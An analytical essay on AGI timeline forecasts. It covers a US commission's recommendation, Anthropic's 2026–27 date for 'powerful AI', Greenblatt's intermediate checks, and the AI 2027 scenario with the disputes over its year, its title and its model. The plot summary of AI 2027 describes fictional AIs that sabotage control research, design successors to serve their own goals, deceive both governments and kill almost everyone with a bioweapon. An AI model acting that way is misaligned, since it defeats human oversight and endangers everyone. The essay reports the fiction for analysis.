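The recommendation gives no year for AGI and cites no source. The chapter does mention 2027, but as the deadline Beijing's city government set for becoming self-reliant in AI computing infrastructure.

Both the recommendation and Aschenbrenner's essays treat AGI as a national-security prize, China as the rival and the atomic bomb as the precedent. The similarity suggests, but doesn't show, that the commissioners took the idea from him. The Manhattan Project is an obvious comparison, and the chapter draws partly on a hearing the commission held in February 2024, four months before the essays appeared. The two projects also differ. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the work because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, and he pictured the last stage taking place in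 a secure government facility, whereas the commission wanted to pay private companies to do the work.

Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February. Michael Kuiken, who said he had proposed the idea to his colleagues, mentioned neither the essays nor a year. He argued that the United States should assume it might be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not count on its intelligence agencies for warning. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, added that recent Chinese progress had come at a useful moment, while the new administration was considering tighter export controls. Neither man's argument depended on a forecast, because if a rival might already be ahead, the case for hurrying is the same whether AGI is three years away or ten. That may be why the commission never gave a date.

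The proposal defined its goal carelessly. The commission described AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, which would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely asked which of the two it meant. The first half could describe a system that merely equals people, while the second describes one above the level of a TED-AI and close to superintelligence. With such an ambiguous definition, a government could spend years and a great deal of money without being able to tell whether it had built AGI.

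Lovely's main complaint was that the report offered no evidence for what one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had told Reuters, that China was "racing towards AGI". He found that the report mentions AGI only in the passages that recommend a race. China's 2017 plan for AI aims for world leadership by 2030, but its target was an industry worth a trillion yuan, about $190 billion in his conversion, which looks more like ordinary industrial policy than an attempt to build a superhuman mind. He also listed mistakes in the report, such as repeated references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

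Seth, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with the conclusion but disliked the argument. He wrote that a public statement from 2017 is very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately intended in 2024, and that someone can confuse the names of chatbots and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. He doubted that China was racing yet but thought an American programme might persuade it to start. Lovely replied that if a commission with this job could find no evidence of a race, that was itself informative. This seems right, since the commission had strong reason to publish such evidence, although a public report would leave out anything secret.

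Policy groups in Washington were more willing to name years. The Special Competitive Studies Project wrote on its page *Artificial Intelligence* that AGI could arrive "as soon as 2025-2027". The Foundation for American Innovation, in its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote that forecasts showed weaker forms of AGI, systems that could replace much of the work people do at a computer, emerging as early as 2026. It gave 2030 for "strong" AGI, meaning robots that could assemble a car from written instructions.

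Both groups were giving earliest dates, which are closer to a 10th percentile than to a median. The SCSP gave more than one such date, and 2027 was the last of them. A reader who remembers only the year forgets that it was an earliest date.

### Anthropic's own date

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went further than either group. In March 2025 it answered a White House request for ideas on the same Action Plan and gave a date for what it calls "powerful AI". The term comes from Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and describes something well beyond Aschenbrenner's automated engineer. Anthropic (2025) listed four properties:

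- intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- the use of every digital tool available to a person who works at a computer
- the ability to work through a complex task alone for hours, days or even weeks
- control of laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

Amodei had added in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the same computers could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

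Anthropic's submission to the White House cited Amodei's essay for the date, not Aschenbrenner's, but the two forecasts are similar because both men were extrapolating the growth of computing. Anthropic projected that training one leading model would take about 5 gigawatts by 2027, somewhat more than the 3 gigawatts that Aschenbrenner's trend implies for that year. Anyone who doubts that more computing will produce an AI researcher has the same reason to doubt both dates, so the second adds less support to the first than it may seem to. Anthropic also had requests for the government, including stricter export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027, and a near date made them look more urgent. That doesn't mean the company was insincere, since it would have asked for the same things if it believed the date.

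Within half a year, Amodei and his company put the timing in four different ways.

| Where | Wording |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or might take much longer |
| Submission to the White House, 6 March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| The same submission, on its first page | "will be built during this Administration" |
| Anthropic's web post about the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" |

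The last of these is the strongest and the one people usually quote. In the post, Anthropic attributed the expectation to Amodei's essay, but he had given that date only as the earliest that powerful AI could come. The document that the White House received kept the weaker version.

The wording determines when the company's forecasts could be proved wrong. Nothing that happens in 2027 can refute the submission's phrase "could emerge as soon as", because it states only a possibility. The submission's one firm claim, about the present administration, cannot be proved wrong until January 2029. Only the web post's forecast can be checked in 2027.

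### What the prediction commits Anthropic to

Ryan Greenblatt tried to turn the post into something testable in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. As far as he knew, Anthropic was then the only AI company with an official date for AGI. (While he was finishing the piece, OpenAI announced the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the company might be quite wrong about its dates.)

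Greenblatt inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI must be able to carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people do now. It must also be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory in most fields. Finally, it must be able to do the great majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies running to do perhaps a quarter or more of that work in the United States.

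He read "early 2027" as the first third of the year, but was willing to extend it to the first half. If AI systems plainly cannot do these things at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. The first ability is the easiest to judge, at least for people at AI companies, who will know whether they still have research to do. Outsiders may have to wait longer to find out if a company doesn't release its best system.

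Greenblatt then asked how likely Anthropic thought this was. He took "we expect" to mean more than 50%. At other times Amodei and his colleagues said "could" or "pretty well on track", which suggested to him a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. "Will be built during this Administration" sounded to him like 80% by January 2029, but a forecaster could hold that view and still give only 25% to early 2027. For the sake of argument, he assumed Anthropic's figure was 50%, while his own was about 6%.

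Anthropic gave a 50% chance that powerful AI would not arrive by July 2027, and Greenblatt gave 94%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the evidence will favour Greenblatt by a little under 2 to 1, whereas its arrival would favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1. One missed date is therefore weak grounds for dismissing the company's judgement, and Greenblatt said as much, though he wanted Anthropic to admit a miss and change its forecast if one came.

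### Checking it before 2027

If the prediction is right, the world needs to prepare before the deadline, so Greenblatt looked for intermediate predictions to check and found only one set. In March 2025 Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Greenblatt judged that the 90% prediction had not come true by the autumn. He also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure of progress. Claude was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed, yet the engineers estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

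So he wrote the missing predictions himself. In the *AI 2027* storyline, a comparable system appears in September 2027, and he moved that event to March 2027. He also judged that the real world in October 2025 was about four months behind the story. He therefore had to fit 27 months of the story into 17. In the table, "usually" means more than half the time.

| Month | Speed-up for research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
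|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes a task that takes an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes a two-week task |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes a task of many months |
| December 2026 | Engineers no longer needed | Does virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Does virtually all AI research and development |
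| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March 2026. His main reason was METR's trend in time horizons. Projected forward from late 2025, it reached 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. He halved these figures because he thought real tasks inside a company were harder than METR's tests. This reduced the 50% figure to eight hours, or one working day, which is far short of automating all engineering.

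Greenblatt thought AI would eventually speed up its own development enough to beat the trend, but not so soon. He estimated that even if AI made engineers ten times faster, overall progress would be only about 70% faster, since research also needs computing power and good ideas. He also expected the last few missing skills to be hard for AI to acquire. An AI can often beat an ordinary professional more than a year before it beats the best one, and a company that wants to do without engineers needs it to beat the best on the hardest problems. He thought one to four years might pass between automated engineering and powerful AI.

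He took one counterargument seriously. Eighteen months before he wrote, AI systems could hardly program on their own, and by late 2025 they were fairly good at it. Anyone who looked only at that change might expect them to program fully on their own within another eighteen months, and might reasonably distrust a trend line with so short a history. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

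The first check favours the faster timeline on one measure. METR's May 2026 figure for Claude Mythos Preview was already at the level that Greenblatt's trend reached only in December. Halving that figure, as Greenblatt's conversion does, gives the one-day task in the row for March. But his conversion was a guess, and it leaves out the column on engineers' speed, which is harder to observe and matters more. METR's current tests also can't reliably measure the two-week task in the next row, which is 80 hours of work, or 160 on METR's scale before halving. That is ten times their limit.

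If AI had been completing two-week tasks by June 2026 and making engineers three times faster, Greenblatt would still have put the odds of powerful AI by early 2027 at only about 15%, up from 6%. His median estimate for its arrival would have been the start of 2031.

He nonetheless thought that systems at least as capable as Anthropic's powerful AI were plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and that society was badly underprepared for them. Anthropic had not withdrawn the date by then. Jack Clark, a co-founder, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like the same view.

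## The AI 2027 scenario, its title and its authors' own estimates, April 2025

On 3 April 2025, four weeks after Anthropic sent the White House a date for an advanced AI system and a list of its abilities, AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. The scenario described month by month how such a system might come about and how people would respond.

Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, had published a similar scenario in August 2021, a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" that described the next five years of AI. He had intended to continue to AGI and beyond, but he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026, as he wrote when AI 2027 came out. OpenAI then hired him, which limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 and founded AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

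People took the sequel seriously in large part because of the 2021 post. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the post got many things wrong but credit it with foreseeing $100 million training runs, sweeping controls on chip exports and models that reason in writing before they answer, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's prose, praised the post more strongly in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, writing "He got it all right" before listing exceptions. Kokotajlo had predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. AI beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, three years before he expected. The rise in AI-generated propaganda he predicted had not happened.

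Two of those three mistakes put an event too late, so the post gives no sign that Kokotajlo habitually expects things too soon. It is good evidence that he could extrapolate AI trends for three or four years, but much weaker evidence about 2027, because the sequel's main event is AI taking over AI research, and nothing in the earlier post tested his judgement about that.

### From stumbling agents to superintelligence

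The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses. The agents are unreliable and few people use them, but specialised coding agents are starting to change how programmers work. OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres and trains its models to be especially good at AI research, because it wants to stay ahead of China and its American competitors.

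The authors measure the effect with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which they take to be about half of all AI progress. Computing power, the other half, grows at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast as normal.

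| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, quick at well-specified coding problems and bad at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | 250,000 copies of Agent-3, running most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50 |
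| December 2027 | Superintelligence | |

AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks, as the row for March shows. OpenBrain runs enough copies of Agent-3 to equal 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. That is the labour of 1.5 million top programmers, but it only quadruples the rate of algorithmic progress, because OpenBrain still needs computing power for experiments and good ideas about which ones to run.

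The next step therefore matters more to the story than the automation of coding. OpenBrain uses its new workforce to build training environments for research taste, and by September it has an AI that is better at research than any person. The team guessed that people working without AI would need about three and a half years to make this step, and that AI would speed up the work 5 times at the start and 25 times by the end. With that speedup, the step takes about four months, close to the five or six in the story. If the multiplier stayed at 5, it would take more than eight months. The explosion of 2027 depends on each improvement making the next one faster, and the team had no direct measurement of how strong that effect would be.

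In the scenario, China's leaders begin to nationalise their AI research in mid-2026 and gather it around a giant data centre at a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. In June OpenBrain has what the story, borrowing Amodei's phrase, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The public learns little until July, when OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheaper version of Agent-3.

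By then the AI systems have begun to develop goals of their own. The company finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a departing employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether a committee of officials and company leaders votes to keep racing or slow down.

In the race ending, Agent-4 designs its successor to serve its own goals, and both companies and the government come to depend on it. Robots build factories that build more robots through 2028 and 2029. The United States and China agree to merge their AIs into one that is supposed to keep the peace, without realising that both AIs are working against them. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer way of building AI, and ends up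 with systems that do what their overseers want. Alexander expected that a few dozen technology magnates and senior American officials would then hold most of the power.

Lifland discussed these choices in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026. The team wrote the second ending partly because it feared that a single ending would make it look more certain than it was, and partly because it wanted to know what success would require. For a while the authors tried to write a version in which people needed much longer than a few months to make AI safe and still managed it, but they could not make the politics believable. They were also less sure of extinction than the race ending suggests. Lifland recalled that many of them gave close to a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, and his own figure was lower by 2026.

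### How the story got its year

Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, joined them full time around mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked on the forecasts of computing power and security. Alexander volunteered in October and rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, or war games, and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI policy and dozens on the technology.

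The team set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the writing began, and the scenario was supposed to express his view. One of his co-authors later defended this as better than design by committee and added that the team had few strong disagreements, but they did disagree about timing. In January 2024, the month the team began the first draft, Lifland gave 2038 as his own median for AGI, eleven years after the date of the story he was helping to write.

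Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long projects, which require them to notice their mistakes and change course when a plan isn't working. Kokotajlo thought a few more orders of magnitude of training for this might be enough, because companies had done little of it. He also couldn't find a benchmark on which AI systems would still be short of the top score after 2027 if the trend continued.

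That last observation is weaker than it sounds, because researchers build benchmarks from tasks that are short, tidy and easy to mark, and seldom build one hard enough to last a decade. In most years, a forecaster could have found that AI systems would soon get top marks on the existing tests. To predict AGI from this, Kokotajlo also had to assume that a system with top marks would be nearly able to do the job, and he later changed his mind about that.

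METR's chart of time horizons, the best-known evidence for short timelines, came too late to influence the choice of 2027. METR published it shortly before the scenario appeared, and Kokotajlo told a reader that he and his colleagues had already formed their views and mostly finished writing. The supplements also influenced the plot less than their place on the website suggests. The team copied its forecasts of computing power straight into the story, and its work on takeoff helped to space out the milestones. But Lifland said that the forecasts of timelines and takeoff were mainly meant to explain the authors' reasoning. They came late in the project, when moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

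Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 before publication. The team considered shifting everything by a year but decided that the change would take too long and would not affect the story's implications. Alexander wrote that the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". According to Kokotajlo, the team would have rewritten the story if the later modelling had made 2027 look implausible. It is reasonable to use a model to check whether a date is plausible, but this is a much weaker test than using it to estimate the date.

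Some readers objected that a story built from the most plausible next step will run too fast, because it leaves out unlikely delays. A war over Taiwan or a sudden law could delay AI by years, while few surprises could speed it up by as much. Lifland partly agreed about the method and thought the team should probably have included more unlikely events. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome will never include one, yet the chance of at least one in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is about 60%. The objection explains why the plot feels smooth, but it doesn't show that the year is too early, because Kokotajlo chose the year before anyone had worked out the steps.

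### What the authors expected in April 2025

Kokotajlo had expected AGI soon for several years. AI Futures Project later collected his earlier statements.

| When he said it | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| January 2025 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |

The first two entries are rough because the project inferred the medians from other estimates. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The entry for November 2020 comes from the remark about the "point of no return". Even so, most of the change in his forecast clearly happened by the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so he doesn't fit the popular idea that chatbots frightened forecasters into short timelines.

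His median then stayed at 2027 for more than two years, while the expected wait fell from about four and a half years to two and a half. A median usually drifts towards later dates as time passes, so events had to move fast enough to offset this.

In February 2025 he moved it to 2028. He said his main reason was an argument Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the timelines supplement. They argued that an AI that has mastered the benchmarks will still have to close several gaps before it can do the real job, an issue he had passed over a year earlier. He acknowledged that their argument might not have been the true cause, and suspected that he found it convincing because companies were getting disappointing results from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

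Lifland's estimates were moving in the other direction. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021 and about 2050 in July 2022, after AI systems did far better on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than he had predicted. It fell from 2038 in January 2024 to 2035 by the middle of the year, 2032 in December and 2031 by publication. He doesn't remember all the reasons, but he suspects he was influenced by spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines, which is a reason to treat the two men's forecasts as not fully independent. The December change is easier to defend, because early versions of the timelines model had given earlier dates than he expected and AI systems had scored higher than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks.

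These were the medians on publication day, with the 80% intervals that Lifland and Jurkovic gave in the supplement.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | |
| Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch, three forecasters | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

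In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. Every median in the table is later than both dates, even those for the coder, the easiest milestone. March 2027 was only a little earlier than Jurkovic expected a superhuman coder, but the FutureSearch forecasters gave about a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive by then. Jurkovic and FutureSearch contributed to the supplement and did not write the story, but Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that the story's authors had medians for the superhuman coder between 2028 and 2030.

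Alexander gave the clearest short statement of what the team as a whole believed in his newsletter. He subtitled the announcement "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and asked whether the team really thought things would move so fast. "Sort of no," he answered. He said that he and others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least as quickly as the story.

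In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes one year to go from mostly doing the work of a research engineer to surpassing everyone at everything. The authors called that pace roughly their median guess, whereas the date the explosion starts in the story was their mode and earlier than their medians. They thought the explosion could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower. At the slow end it would take five years, so a story that began on schedule in January 2027 would reach superintelligence at the end of 2031. At the fast end it would take about ten weeks.

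### Where a reader could find the later dates

The authors disclosed on the website that their estimates were later than the dates in the story. The first footnote, attached to the sentence in the foreword that calls the scenario their "best guess", gave Kokotajlo's median as having moved to 2028. In a box at the end of 2026, the authors warned that the forecast was much better grounded up to that point than after it. In another box, in the chapter for March 2027, they gave the range of their medians and explained that 2027 was the most likely year for a superhuman coder. The supplement included their full distributions.

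A reader had to look for all of these. The hedges in the foreword were honest but did not indicate that the guess was on the early side. Someone who skipped the footnote would find the later medians only by reading nearly two years into the story and opening a box. The supplement was harder to read. Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, offered *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* as a shorter account for people who had not read all 24 pages.

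The published numbers are also inconsistent. The March box gives 2028 as the median from the method that extrapolates time horizons, while the supplement's summary table gives 2027 for that method and 2028 for the other one. The difference is small, and neither figure is what the authors believed after adjusting for the models' faults. Still, it is understandable that journalists lost track of which date belonged to whom.

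Kokotajlo has said he didn't expect people to make so much of the difference between his mode and his median. He had posted about the change on social media and explained it to a *New York Times* reporter before the scenario came out. Another member of the team later conceded that they should probably have made their uncertainty clearer or taken the time to move the story to a later year. That seems right. One sentence in the foreword would have mostly solved the problem, and the authors added one in November 2025.

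### Choosing the title

The title was the most visible statement about the date, and the team chose it by an internal survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like". He liked that it echoed his 2021 post, because he saw the project as keeping his promise to finish that story. His second choice was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

He recalls that the last of these was at first his second choice. Discussions within the team then convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". "AI 2027" meets both conditions better than any of his three. He still used the longer phrase as an unofficial subtitle when he copied the first half of the story to a forum for AI researchers.

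With hindsight, Kokotajlo thinks that only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been a better title. It would have described the subject and left the year to the text. The year might still have appeared in the web address, though, since the survey paired that title with superintelligence2027.com. One reader also pointed out that the scenario hardly fits the title, since nearly all of it is about how and when powerful AI arrives, and only about seven paragraphs describe superintelligence itself.

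A co-author has said that the team did not explicitly consider how well the year would spread when it decided to set the story in 2027. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's account of the title, because the team chose the year first and the title separately. It could have given the story almost any name, and it decided to put the year in the title shortly before or after its lead author's median estimate moved to 2028.

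### The dispute over the title

The sharpest criticism came from people who share the authors' fear of advanced AI. One of them, whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project, argued that the title attracted attention in 2025 but would damage the credibility that everyone worried about AI would need in 2027. If that year passed uneventfully, this critic argued, the public would remember a failed prediction and distrust other warnings about AI, including those from people who had never named a date. Another compared the likely result to how people in 2013 saw those who had expected the world to end in 2012. A third suggested that even 2030 would sound absurdly soon to most people, so a more conservative year would have been nearly as shocking and stayed relevant for longer.

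Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have picked another title if its adviser had objected before the launch. The adviser had kept quiet, thinking an objection would make no difference, and accepted that this might have been a mistake. The exchange suggests that nobody on the team considered the title essential to the project.

Others defended the title. One argued that people who believe AGI may be very close should say so loudly, so that others can prepare in time and correct them if they turn out to be wrong. In the foreword, Kokotajlo and colleagues make a similar case for concrete predictions in general, which allow people to "evaluate years later who was right". One commenter thought AGI would probably take longer than the story suggests, but still approved of the title and doubted that the alternatives would have gained as much attention.

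The argument from testability is flawed because a date is a good test of forecasters only if they expect the event by then. None of the authors gave AGI even a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, so they all thought the year would probably pass without it. If it does, their actual forecasts will have lost very little credibility, but the title will look plainly wrong to everyone who never read the first footnote.

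The duty to speak frankly doesn't settle the matter either, because Kokotajlo could have stated his median and his most likely year under any title. A better defence is that people should hear about a serious danger long before it becomes probable. A one-in-five chance of superintelligence within three years would deserve a loud warning, and the warning would not be foolish if the danger failed to appear. But such a warning needs to state the odds, and "AI 2027" is too short a title to include them.

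Another commenter doubted that the choice of title would matter much in the end. If AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that nobody still regards it as an ordinary technology, the commenter argued, people will forgive a title that was a year or two early, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped. This is persuasive for the two extremes but less so for the cases in between, such as a world in which AI has automated much of programming and most people still have their jobs. A reader in that world might reasonably conclude either that the authors were nearly right or that they had raised a false alarm, and the year in the title could well determine which conclusion the reader reaches.

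In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that people focused on the timing of AGI more than the team had expected, and that the name was one of several reasons. He was glad that many readers had come to believe AGI could happen quickly, which was what the team wanted to convey, but some of them fixed on exactly 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. The scenario got about as much attention as he had hoped for in his most optimistic tenth of outcomes, but he was disappointed that so few people used it to write good alternatives.

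The team has since said it hopes to communicate its uncertainty better, partly by setting later scenarios further in the future. It called a newer one *AI 2040*.

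## The forecasting model behind AI 2027 and its critics, April to August 2025

Kokotajlo chose 2027 before his team had finished modelling AI timelines, but they published a model with the story to explain why they found 2027 plausible. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a leading company would have a superhuman coder, which arrives in March 2027 in the story. One method extends METR's trend in time horizons. The other predicts when AI will master a research benchmark, then adds the time it needs to learn what the benchmark leaves out.

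### Extending the time horizon

The first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. A forecaster chooses the task length that a superhuman coder must handle at the same success rate. The computer then calculates how many times the task length has to double to get from 15 minutes to that target, and how long the doublings take.

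Jurkovic thought a horizon of about a month and a half would be enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland thought such a coder would have to handle six-month projects at a real company, and he raised this to ten years for METR's tests because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and the people METR timed were not always experts and didn't know the code. He was very unsure of the ten-year figure, with an 80% interval of one month to 1,200 years.

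METR had found that horizons doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 onwards, though the faster estimate was based on only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months, which is closer to the recent pace. In the runs where progress speeds up, which Lifland weighted at 45%, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Forecasters call this superexponential because steady doubling is already exponential.

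The model also accounts for AI speeding up the research. Algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 times its normal speed and rises to 8.5 times by the time the superhuman coder arrives on Lifland's estimate, or 5.5 times on Jurkovic's. The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than the ones they release.

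Both forecasters got a median of 2027. Lifland's was August 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. His required horizon was about 80 times Jurkovic's, but the accelerating curve still put their medians in the same year.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T. The second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on, so n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

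As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches 10T but never exceeds it. Infinitely many doublings therefore take no longer than ten doublings on a steady trend. If T is five months, AI passes every horizon, however long, within 50 months. With the supplement's 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, or around the start of 2029 counting from April 2025.

The table shows the formula's results for several starting points and requirements, with a year counted as 2,000 working hours, as in the supplement. It leaves out the speed-up from AI research, which would reduce every figure.

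| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Months at a steady pace | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes | 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | 104 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 | 45 |

On the accelerating curve, Lifland's much stricter requirement delays the date by only eight months compared with Jurkovic's. Raising the required horizon from ten years to 1,200 years adds another four months. Lifland used the required horizon to express his doubts about whether METR's tests resemble real work, so on this curve even very large doubts barely delay the date.

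The limit depends heavily on the other two inputs. Over Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for T, from 2.5 to 9 months, it ranges from 25 to 90 months. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the limit would be 20T, or 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30 months. The April version treated the 10% as certain, and the supplement gave no calculation to support it.

### Benchmarks and gaps

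The second method starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, close to the 0.66 that the median human tester reached in eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic set the threshold at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could achieve in that time. An S-shaped curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland then used his judgement to widen the range of dates to between September 2025 and January 2031.

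An AI that masters RE-Bench would still lack many of the skills of a company's engineers. The forecasters listed seven gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Work in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
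| Work from a vague description, without tests to check the result | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handle several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Do the specialised work of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Become fast and cheap enough | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Each figure is a median with a wide range around it. The simulation adds up the gaps and converts the total into calendar time, allowing for AI that increasingly speeds up the work. It also assumes that computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly from the late 2020s. The resulting median dates were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch.

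Lifland placed much more weight on this method because it makes the gaps explicit. But the evidence for most of the gaps was thin. To estimate how long AI would need to learn to work without outside feedback, he guessed a range of months, then multiplied it by a second guess and a third. He had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, combine them into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, and wrote that "this seems roughly right so I'll go with that". The result is a judgement, though he was open about how he reached it, and it is hard to think of a much better procedure when nobody has measured how long this learning takes.

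### Why FutureSearch expected it later

The FutureSearch forecasters used the same method and got a date four years later than Lifland's. Their medians in the table add up to about 75 months, against 42.5 for his. A sum of medians is not the median of the total, but comparing the medians shows where the two sides differed. FutureSearch was more optimistic than Lifland about longer tasks, where the data are best. The gaps for large codebases, missing feedback and whatever the forecasters had overlooked account for almost all of the difference, and they were among those with the least data.

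On the day the scenario came out, *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) explained why FutureSearch thought these developments would come "much later" even if they happened as described. AI research depends on experiments that can take weeks or months, and engineers need to know a lot about their organisation and colleagues. The scenario allows for both, but Schwarz and colleagues suspected that it underestimated them.

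They also doubted that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for its own use, because OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI. Later that year, OpenAI made an automated AI researcher a public goal, which makes this argument look weaker.

Their last reason was that a slower timetable would give the government more time to step in. They thought this might be the most important consideration. The published model's dates assume that no government slows development, so this is an objection to treating those dates as a forecast of what will happen, not to the model itself.

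### titotal on the accelerating curve

The most detailed criticism came in June from titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the code as well as the write-up and sent Lifland the article to check for errors before publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied first in a comment and then, in December, point by point in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025).

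titotal's main target was the accelerating curve, which passes every possible horizon on a date that has nothing to do with how capable AI was at the start. A Reddit user had tested this by lowering the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, because the steady runs now took far longer, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026. AI 2027 took its year from a mode, and in this model the mode hardly responded to the evidence about what AI could already do.

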